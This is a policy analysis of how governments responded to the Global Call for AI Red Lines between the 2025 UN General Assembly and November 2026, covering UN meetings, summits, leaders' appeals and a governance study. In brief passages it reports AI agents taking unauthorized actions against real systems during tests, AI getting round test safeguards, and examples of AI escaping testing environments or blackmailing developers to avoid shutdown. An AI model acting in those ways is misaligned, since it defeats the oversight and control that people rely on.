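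The UN's own leaders did not use the launch to promote the call either. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Guterres set out policy, science and capacity as the three pillars of the new system. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, quoted Ressa at some length, but the quotation was about facts, truth and trust. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025), she described the main challenges as the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, slow governance, and energy use. Three days earlier, she had presided over the ceremony where Ressa announced the campaign, so she almost certainly knew of it. In any case, neither she nor Guterres spoke for a government.

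In the general debate, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, asked for "global rules now for how AI can be used in weapons" and said this was as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not propose a ban on weapons that use AI. His foreign minister repeated the passage in the Council on Thursday and also said that Ukraine was using AI to defend itself.

### AI Safety Connect

Thursday's side event at UN headquarters was the campaign's best chance to talk to officials, since Axios reports that the hosts meant it to prompt discussion of global red lines for AI. Policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India took part, as did people from the OECD and from AI safety institutes in Canada, China and Singapore. No US officials spoke.

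In the remarks that Communications of the ACM quotes, the ministers and officials kept to general principles. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said countries must always deploy AI in line with human rights and humanitarian law. Josephine Teo of Singapore said public trust "has to be earned". S. Krishnan of India wanted AI to be "a force for democratization", with openly available data and algorithms. Minyoung Han, a South Korean official, called safety a cornerstone of his country's research. These governments had taken the first step by engaging with the campaign's allies, but none of these remarks would have committed them to a prohibition.

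The panel on red lines had no government speaker. Segerie and Iliadis spoke with Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who supported the call. Iliadis asked whether red lines would "stop innovation", and Aguirre replied that unregulated development was not the same as progress. In his keynote, Aguirre said the call represented "a very strong consensus". That fairly described the signatories, but a minister from an undecided government would have learned more if another minister had answered Iliadis's question.

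Chris Meserole, who runs an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, came closer to addressing the campaign's subject than the officials did. He explained how the Forum works with its members, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, especially for biology and cybersecurity. A government that wanted to propose a testable red line could have started with those thresholds.

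Finland, Singapore and India had a second chance to discuss red lines that day, in the resumed Security Council debate, but none of them did. Iceland's foreign minister, speaking for the five Nordic countries, including Finland, supported meaningful human control as a general principle. Singapore's foreign minister wanted "guardrails", and India warned against stigmatizing technology. The three governments had sent different people to this debate than to the earlier discussion of red lines.

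Nicolas Miailhe, one of the event's founders, told Axios that he wanted the US government to be "more publicly supportive". His chief of staff, Uma Kalkar, said that Americans, though not always government officials, had attended the group's events and that Washington was not ignoring the subject. That may be true of private conversations, but the US made its public position clear that week.

### What Washington rejected and what it left open

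White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, in his speech to the Council on Wednesday, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress. This was an attack on one of the main reasons for the call, and Bengio had warned at the same meeting that AI might escape human control. But Kratsios did not mention the call or red lines, so his speech was not a formal US rejection of either.

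His speech was a change of policy. The United States had convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI as recently as December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In February 2025 the new administration refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but CSIS notes that officials had not yet rejected global governance outright. By September the United States was the only country openly opposing the UN effort.

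Yet the day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI-based system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and said the UN could play a "constructive" role. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* also reports that American diplomats later said they would cooperate with "like-minded nations" on governance that encouraged innovation. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, thought that people had misread American scepticism and that there was still room for US leadership.

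Trump proposed using AI to help enforce a ban on weapons, while the campaign wants to ban AI that helps people make them. An American negotiator could easily accept the first and refuse the second, because only the second restricts American companies. But the proposals share a purpose, since a government that wants to catch people making biological weapons has good reason to stop AI models from teaching them how. A short agreement requiring each country to make its own developers keep models from giving such help would not have needed the central control that Kratsios had objected to.

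This also had some support elsewhere. Guatemala named weapons of mass destruction among its red lines, Morocco suggested Resolution 1540 as a model, and Lammy warned about new chemical and biological weapons within reach of "malign actors". Guterres told the Council that AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to acquire. The campaign could have answered Trump's speech with one draft sentence on biological weapons, which Washington would have found harder to dismiss than a general demand for red lines.

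The choice of forum would still have been difficult. The United States preferred coalitions of like-minded countries, and its AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a goal. Russia objected to such coalitions. It also told the Security Council, where it has a veto, that discussing AI's effects on non-proliferation there was "at the very least premature". The members of the Biological Weapons Convention would have been a more natural group to ask, since they include the United States, China and Russia and have already accepted the underlying ban.

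### Why a sympathetic delegation might have stayed silent

No government explained why it had not mentioned the call, so the reasons have to be inferred. The simplest explanation is that many speakers had probably never heard of it or had other priorities. Developing countries wanted computing power, training and a voice in the rules. Iraq, speaking for their main bloc at the Dialogue's launch, asked for action on unequal infrastructure and skills. A minister with three minutes to speak may have considered a ban on self-replicating AI a matter for others.

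As in the general debate, many delegations had probably settled their positions before the call came out. Security Council Report had announced on 29 August that the Council debate would take place, and South Korea sent out its concept paper on 18 September. Morocco's foreign minister could not leave another meeting, so an official read out his approved statement, which left little room for additions. But preparation cannot explain everything. Pirc Musar added a comment on a briefing she had just heard, and the ten delegations that spoke on Friday did so four days after the launch and a day after Guatemala's suggestion.

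The lack of a draft text was probably a bigger obstacle. Portugal's president could support a ban on autonomous weapons in one sentence because Guterres had already recommended a treaty, and governments had been discussing these weapons in an expert group in Geneva. Denmark could cite a declaration on the subject from the Paris summit, which it had endorsed. The Global Call had no sponsor, no meeting to attend and no list of agreed prohibitions. A diplomat who wanted to endorse it would have had to explain to colleagues at home which red lines the country was accepting, and the organizers had deliberately left that open.

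The risk of opposing Washington is harder to judge. Kratsios had offered American AI technology to allies and trading partners in the same speech, and governments hoping for chips and models had a reason not to demand bans on the companies that make them. Ukraine and the Baltic states also depended on the United States for their security. However, more than a dozen governments praised the Panel or the Dialogue in the Council debate, even though they knew Washington disapproved of UN governance. This carried little risk because the Assembly had created both bodies by consensus and almost everyone else supported them, whereas the first government to endorse the call would have done so without other governments beside it.

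## Following up from New York to the Geneva meeting

The first government to endorse the call would have stood alone, so the organizers spent the following months looking for several that might endorse it together. The Global Call for AI Red Lines website describes four steps that states and UN bodies could take before or during the Geneva session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026.

| Step | What the organizers hoped for | What followed |
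|---|---|---|
| A group of willing states | Pioneering countries take red lines to the G7, G20 and BRICS | Contacts with diplomats, but no group that the campaign names |
| Scientific Panel | A brief on clear and verifiable red lines | A preliminary report in July 2026; first thematic briefs by November |
| New Delhi summit, February | States endorse the first red lines | A campaign workshop, but no endorsement that the campaign reports |
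| Geneva, July | A worldwide consultation and an outcome document defining red lines | A consultation on broader themes and a summary by the two co-chairs |

The organizers wanted states to endorse red lines in New Delhi on the basis of the Panel's work, but the dates made that impossible. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members only in February 2026, the month of the summit. The Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July and had begun publishing thematic briefs by November, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The campaign's website mentions that the 2026 International AI Safety Report recognized red lines as an emerging idea in governance, but that publication is separate from the Panel's report.

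France was probably the best candidate to lead a group of willing states. CeSIA is based in Paris, and France held the G7 presidency for 2026 and named AI safety as a priority in February. But the G7's main AI commitments that summer concerned children, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They included age-appropriate chatbots and coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. The campaign's examples of red lines include a ban on AI-generated abuse material, so the G7 acted on one of its concerns. That was the easiest one to act on, since hardly any government defends such material and many already punish people who make it.

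### New Delhi

The organizers held a workshop in Delhi during the AI Impact Summit. In their account of the campaign's progress, written after the summit, they do not report that any state endorsed a red line there, and they are unlikely to have left out such a success.

António Guterres spoke at the summit mainly about who controls AI. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, he said its future could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires". This message suited the host, which wanted to spread access to the technology. A government could fully agree with it and still oppose every prohibition on the campaign's list.

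Some human rights groups became more interested in red lines after the New Delhi summit. Global Partners Digital, a London digital rights organization, warned then that AI governance was "drifting into a void", and considered red lines a realistic way forward. In *Drawing the Line* (2026), published three days before the Geneva meeting, it said it would ask governments there for clear prohibitions on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. The campaign was gaining allies, but they cared more about dignity and surveillance than about AI systems that copy themselves.

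The most concrete dispute over red lines in early 2026 was between the American company Anthropic and the US government. According to the campaign's website, Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their employers to keep the same limits. Both limits resemble red lines on the use of AI in the campaign's list. The organizers treat the episode as a sign that the world is moving towards agreement, but it is at least as good a sign of the opposite, because the government wanted the limits removed.

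### Six workshops and six domains

The organizers report holding six workshops in five countries within six months and being in contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The first workshop took place in New York in October 2025, alongside the General Assembly. Others followed in London, Singapore and Delhi, and two in Paris, at UNESCO and the university Sciences Po. The London meeting, part of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. Participants across the series included representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, along with researchers from AI companies.

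Twenty countries is about a tenth of the UN's membership, a respectable result for small non-profits. Those governments have reached the first step of uptake, engaging with the campaign. The organizers do not name the diplomats or report what any of them would support, so a contact could have been anything from a discussion of draft wording to a polite conversation after a panel.

Their strongest claim is about what the participants agreed on. They write that the same six domains of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop:

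- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The organizers see "potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable" in this list. "Potential" is fair, but it is doubtful that the workshops reached similar conclusions independently, because the same campaign convened all six. Four of the six domains had also been among the examples on its website since autumn 2025, where participants could have read them beforehand. The settings also attracted people who were already worried about AI. The Athens Roundtable is The Future Society's conference, and one of the Paris workshops was part of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, is also an organizer of the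 campaign.

The other two domains, manipulation and children's safety, are better evidence that the organizers were listening to participants. Neither was on the original list, and the organizers had added both by mid-2026, perhaps because participants kept raising them. Mass surveillance was on the original list but is not one of the six domains. This is odd, because the campaign's website cites a UNESCO recommendation against it that all 193 member states adopted. If the workshops had been a good guide to what governments agree on, mass surveillance should have been near the top.

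Agreement among states would be much stronger evidence than agreement at a workshop. An official at a workshop can say that losing control of AI is unacceptable without consulting anyone. Before a delegation says so at the UN, several ministries may have to approve the statement, including those that want investment from AI companies. Other governments can then quote it back in a negotiation. A UN meeting also includes governments that dislike the idea, whose officials could decline a workshop invitation. The organizers' list of governments represented at the workshops does not include the United States, China or Russia.

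Even if governments agreed on a domain, most of the work would remain. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years and still disagree about whether to ban them. The campaign could learn more by asking each of its twenty or so governments to state in writing which of the six domains should contain a prohibition and what that prohibition would cover. Refusals would also be useful, because the organizers would know where to stop spending time.

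UNESCO's involvement is also more limited than it may seem. Its AI ethics observatory assigned the topic of red lines to a subgroup of a network of civil society organizations and academics. The subgroup has been collecting and refining possible red lines, partly by studying earlier proposals for governing unacceptable risks. This work could produce the draft wording that sympathetic diplomats lacked in New York. But the subgroup's members do not represent states, and UNESCO's member states have not adopted anything the subgroup has written.

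### Li Qiang, JD Vance and Pope Francis

In the same account of events since the launch, the organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines name Chinese premier Li Qiang, American vice president JD Vance and Pope Francis as supporters of binding international guardrails on AI, but do not quote any of them.

The claim is true of Francis, who called for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024. But he died in April 2025, five months before the launch, so his appeal does not belong in a list of developments since then. The organizers may have been thinking of his successor, Leo XIV, who also speaks often about AI.

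At Davos in January 2024, Li said that AI development needed a red line that must not be crossed. In Shanghai in July 2025, he called for a global governance framework and proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. These remarks suggest he might support some kind of limit, but he did not propose a binding prohibition on either occasion.

Vance is the least convincing example. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He may have said something more sympathetic since, but the organizers would need to quote it, because it would depart sharply from the position Michael Kratsios took at the Security Council. An American official who noticed Vance's name on the list would have good reason to distrust the other examples.

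The organizers had a better example elsewhere on the site, where they note that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at their 2026 summit. Although this was a discussion and not an agreement, these two governments matter more than any others for frontier AI.

### What happened in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organizations from outside government took part.

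The United Nations held a worldwide consultation before the Geneva meeting, as the campaign had hoped. It asked for views on four themes, none of them about prohibitions: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe AI and the compatibility of national approaches, and human rights. The themes came from resolution 79/325, which governments had finished before the campaign began. Red lines could still have come up under safety or human rights, and until 28 May a sympathetic minister could have applied to co-chair either discussion.

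Guterres seems to have raised red lines in his opening speech. IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, while Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists the second as human rights. Most likely he talked about red lines that protect human rights, and the two reporters shortened this differently. In September 2025 he had asked the General Assembly for guardrails without mentioning the call, so his use of the phrase "red lines" was progress, though he still did not speak for any government.

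Another part of his speech was closer to the call's content. According to a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the session on safe AI the next day, recalled that he had asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. This resembles the call's "shared thresholds" and its demand for red lines that outsiders can check. But a baseline is weaker than a red line, because a developer that meets it may go ahead. Finlay also remembered Ressa's address, but for its emphasis on scientific evidence, which suited Ressa's new role on the Panel.

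Governments had other priorities. Three international lawyers who reviewed their statements for EJIL: Talk! found that one recurring theme, access to AI technology and the ability to govern it, might lead to commitments. They also found that governments often called for some coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

They also found that countries differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the statements of Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. These omissions do not necessarily mean opposition, since short statements leave out a great deal. Still, campaigners who base red lines on human rights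 may find it harder to win over the large bloc of developing countries whose votes they would need in the General Assembly. A red line on biological weapons would not have this problem, since most of those countries already belong to the convention that bans them.

### The co-chairs' summary

The Geneva meeting produced an 18-page summary, published two months later, on 8 September 2026. The co-chairs, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote it in their own names, and no state had to approve the text.

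López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. First, AI could do a lot for development if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit. Third, everyone must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to work together.

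None of the four areas mentions red lines, prohibitions or thresholds. The wording on children comes closest and overlaps with one of the campaign's six domains, but "protecting children from AI-related harms" does not specify anything that a developer must not do. Loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction do not appear in the four areas. Weapons were always unlikely to be included because the Dialogue is not allowed to discuss military AI, but this does not explain the absence of loss of control.

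The co-chairs also applied a broad standard for convergence. They listed human rights as an area of agreement even though several important statements had not mentioned them. As the Center on International Cooperation notes, they admitted elsewhere in the summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Even by this standard, the four areas of agreement included no sentence on red lines, so the campaign was a long way from the outcome document it had planned.

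Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to go further. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, they welcomed the first meeting and made suggestions for the summary and the next session. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

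Their list includes three of the campaign's six domains: manipulation, lethal weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It omits loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, and adds surveillance and social scoring, which the workshops had not singled out. Both lists came from people who want prohibitions, but these groups were more concerned with human rights.

The same groups were well represented at a separate meeting at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 participants discussed human rights standards for AI. One session covered how to put red lines into practice under international human rights law. López and Tammsaar came to talk about the Dialogue, so the organizers had access to the right people. But according to figures in the Global Network Initiative's *Report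 Launch*, only 19 of the 180 participants represented governments, compared with 70 from civil society.

Panellists at the Dialogue itself also called for red lines when discussing human rights, according to eTrade for all. By July 2026 the phrase was therefore common in Geneva, but mostly among people who could not make commitments on behalf of a state, and mostly in reference to limits on how AI is used. Red lines on how AI systems behave, which set the Global Call apart from older campaigns on surveillance and weapons, had made less progress.

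The timing was unfortunate because evidence of the need for red lines on AI behaviour was growing. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

### What twenty middle powers already prohibit

These incidents appear in the introduction to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), published the following month. The study examined what governments outside the United States and China had already written into their rules. It covered the European Union and 19 countries or other jurisdictions, using data up to 30 July 2026. These rules matter for the campaign because a group of willing states would probably have to come from outside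 the United States and China.

The study has ties to the campaign, so a diplomat should not treat it as an outside assessment. One of its five authors, Caio Machado, works at The Future Society, which co-leads the Global Call, and he helped design and supervise the research. The authors thank both of the campaign's lead organizers, Niki Iliadis for feedback and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie for helping check the findings on individual jurisdictions. The other four authors worked on the study through a summer programme at Arcadia Impact. It is still a working paper. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the main findings are awkward for the campaign.

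Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a jurisdiction that is home to no frontier developer but still influences how companies sell and use AI. They used the threshold in Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. France and Canada therefore qualify, because published third-party estimates put their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, below that threshold.

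They read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in the original, and recorded each relevant provision separately. A survey that only counts laws could rate a country with a vague AI strategy the same as one with a strict licensing rule. The provisions fell into four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had nothing in an area.

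Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have them in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, the kind of model that the campaign is most worried about. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

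The finding on prohibitions matters most for red lines. Existing prohibitions deal with what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as with what the systems can do. In the campaign's terms, most are use red lines, and only about a fifth come near behaviour red lines. Schwab and colleagues point out that enforcement therefore "waits on harm". For example, if a law forbids people to generate sexual images of children, the police can act once someone has made them. But whether a model can produce such images depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settled long before, often in another country.

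This makes the campaign's search for willing states harder than its list of workshop guests suggests. A government that already bans social scoring can offer that ban towards an international agreement, and its officials will know how to enforce it. To ban self-replication, it would need a new kind of law, a body able to test models and a way to make foreign companies cooperate. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study have the power to act on what they find.

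Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that middle powers cannot restrain American developers and should instead concentrate on how people use AI at home. A related argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give stricter countries more paperwork. This works for disclosure rules, but much less well for a red line on model behaviour, because the company may have to change the model itself to comply. Maintaining two versions of a frontier model could be expensive enough that the stricter rule becomes the standard everywhere, at least if it comes from a market as large as the EU's. A developer might leave a smaller market instead.

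Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit. The campaign had mostly planned for states to agree on red lines first and then write them into national law. After New Delhi and Geneva, starting with national law looks more practical. A country could require developers to submit their models for evaluation without waiting for the other 192 UN members, and would gain the staff and test results it needed to argue for a precise red line.

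## Governments' own calls in late 2026 compared with the campaign's demand

On 21 September 2026, one day short of a year after Ressa's speech, the president of Finland, the prime minister of Norway and 20 other leaders published an appeal for control of frontier AI. The campaign had been looking for a coalition like this since its launch. The leaders asked for testing, shared reporting and perhaps a new international institution, but did not propose any prohibitions.

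### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) runs to about 240 words, slightly more than the Global Call. The leaders begin with AI's benefits and then turn to recent events. AI systems have got round the safeguards on tests and entered real-world systems without authorization, and scientists and executives are warning that development could outrun everyone's ability to manage the risks. The leaders make three requests:

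- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks;
- governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations;
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

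Eighteen of the 22 signatories were serving heads of state or government, including Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney, Kenya's William Ruto and Singapore's Lawrence Wong. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. No serving head of government signed the Global Call.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by the following day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither had Guatemala, the only government that had suggested red lines for frontier AI to the Security Council in 2025.

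The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, described the plan more boldly than the signed text, which only asks UN members to "explore" creating such an institution. In the Finnish-language announcement, he urged members to act so that such institutions would exist (President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, was more modest. When a radio presenter asked him what an appeal changes, he conceded that the question was fair, but said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political tool they had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

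### Point by point

| | Global Call, September 2025 | Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Red lines against "universally unacceptable" risks, with none listed | None |
| Thresholds | "Shared thresholds" that bind every provider | Capability thresholds that lead states to meet |
| Verification | "Verifiable" lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" | Independent evaluators and an institution to "enable verification"; no enforcement |
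| Institution | Only on the campaign's website | In the signed text, as something to explore |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None |
| Signatories | More than 200 prominent individuals | 22 leaders in office |

The leaders come closest to a prohibition when they state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This requirement is absolute, but a developer could not tell from it which systems are forbidden. Their request for mandatory testing is more specific, but they address it to companies, which can't make a test legally mandatory, and do not ask governments to pass the necessary laws. A red line is essentially a pass mark, but the Finnish-Norwegian call does not set one or say what should happen when a model fails.

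Both texts use the word "thresholds", but with different meanings. In the Global Call, a threshold is a limit that developers must not cross. In the Finnish-Norwegian call, it is more like a signal for governments to meet. Suppose evaluators find that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the campaign's example line on weapons of mass destruction, the developer could not deploy the model. Under the Finnish-Norwegian plan, governments would meet and might agree to keep the model off the market, or might agree on nothing. In the meantime, the developer could sell it unless national law prevented that.

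At least one news summary blurred this difference. A fact box in the article by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, credited to the Norwegian news agency NTB, describes an institution that would summon states "that cross the limits" already set, which would be close to enforcing red lines against governments. In the English text, AI capabilities cross the thresholds without any state having broken a rule.

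An alarm does have advantages, since governments can agree to meet before they agree on what to ban, and can then decide using evidence about a real model. Field and colleagues had used "red line" in much the same sense in their 2025 interviews. But an alarm suits some dangers better than others. Diplomats could reasonably take a month over a model that gives bad advice on chemistry, as long as the developer holds it back, but a month would be far too long if a system had started copying itself onto other people's computers.

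The leaders were in some ways more specific than the campaign about verification and institutions. The Global Call leaves open who would verify its red lines, whereas the text the 22 leaders signed covers both the evaluators' access and the institution. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter from CeSIA, one of the campaign's organizers, argues for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would establish common red lines and check that developers respect them. The Finnish-Norwegian institution could do the checking, but governments would first have to make a further decision on what to prohibit.

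The leaders also narrowed the subject to frontier models, leaving out mass surveillance, social scoring and autonomous weapons. In the 2025 Security Council debate, only Guatemala had asked for limits on frontier systems themselves. A year later, the leaders of 20 countries treated the control of those systems as a problem for the UN. Governments had moved much closer to the campaign's concerns about frontier systems, but had not moved towards its remedy.

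### Other calls from September to November

A government that adopts its own text gets credit on the uptake scale only if the text contains what the campaign wanted. None of the events below qualifies.

| Date | Who | Main request | Why it does not count as uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Volker Türk, UN rights chief | International red lines | He does not speak for a state |
| 21 September | Finland, Norway and partners | Testing, incident reports, an institution | No red lines and no mention of the campaign |
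| 22 September | Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | No stated prohibitions |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | Various | No text; company leaders made the most specific proposals |
| 9 November | France and other signatories in Paris | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, alerts | Safeguards without agreed limits |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | Investment in AI capacity | No red lines in its main requests |
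| 23 November | António Guterres | A risk framework within a year | He does not speak for a state |

Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closest to the campaign's demand. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he told the Human Rights Council that the countries where companies develop AI, and those in the supply chain, should agree on international red lines. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers so that they won't turn it off, "is AI that is too powerful". Both examples are behaviour red lines, and testers can set up both situations. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits. If a foreign minister had given the same speech, that government would have reached at least the second step, which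 is using the phrase.

Two weeks later, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made the most ambitious legal proposal collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). He said a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. A convention would bind its members, which is more than the campaign expected by the end of 2026, but it need not prohibit anything, as the 1985 ozone convention showed. Erdoğan's proposal would have been much closer to the campaign's demand if he had named something the convention should forbid.

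### The Security Council hears from the companies

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and used it for a briefing on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk of losing human control. A year earlier, members had disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI. France argued that it should because AI was spreading expertise that people could misuse for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

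Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei, who had not signed the Global Call, made the clearest proposal for a prohibition. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, "such as prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons", in the words of Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He paired this red line on AI use with a way to check it, through systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do.

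Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the scientists in Beijing had wanted in 2024. The rule would still be conditional, since a company with good enough evidence could build any system. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Altman did not specify who would judge the evidence.

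Bengio had told the Council about the call for red lines in his 2025 briefing. This time, according to Xinhua, he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He now co-chaired the UN's Scientific Panel, which may have made him more careful about recommending prohibitions.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write rules together within the UN and create a global governance mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, also wanted humans to keep control of AI, but its representative said each state should decide on those controls for itself, which is close to the opposite of a shared red line.

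### The Paris declaration

Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many of them on video. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the resulting declaration alongside governments, whereas no AI companies signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

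Sources disagree about which countries signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) reports that the French list had twelve countries on 10 November, including Kenya, but that Britain and Japan had attended without signing. Organizers kept the declaration open to new signatures, which explains some of the growth in the list but not the disagreement about Britain and Japan.

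The wording differs between versions. In the Canadian version, participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list, which is the most important word in the sentence for the Global Call's supporters.

One commitment that developers made in Paris is very close to an example on the campaign's website, which suggests prohibiting systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them. The developers promised to be able to stop any model operations "within their control", even while a model is being trained or only their own staff are using it. But a copy that has escaped to someone else's computer, or an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, is no longer within the developer's control. The promise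 therefore covers ordinary emergencies but not the loss of control that the campaign's red line was meant to address.

Other commitments also have loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so Technomedia reasonably asks whether an outside expert will ever examine a model before its release. Signatories promise to follow the safety standards of national authorities, which may differ from country to country. CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, which the Global Call had asked for.

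### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

Two weeks later, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, but the outcome was mainly about access to AI. The Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She may have meant the Finnish-Norwegian call, which uses similar language.

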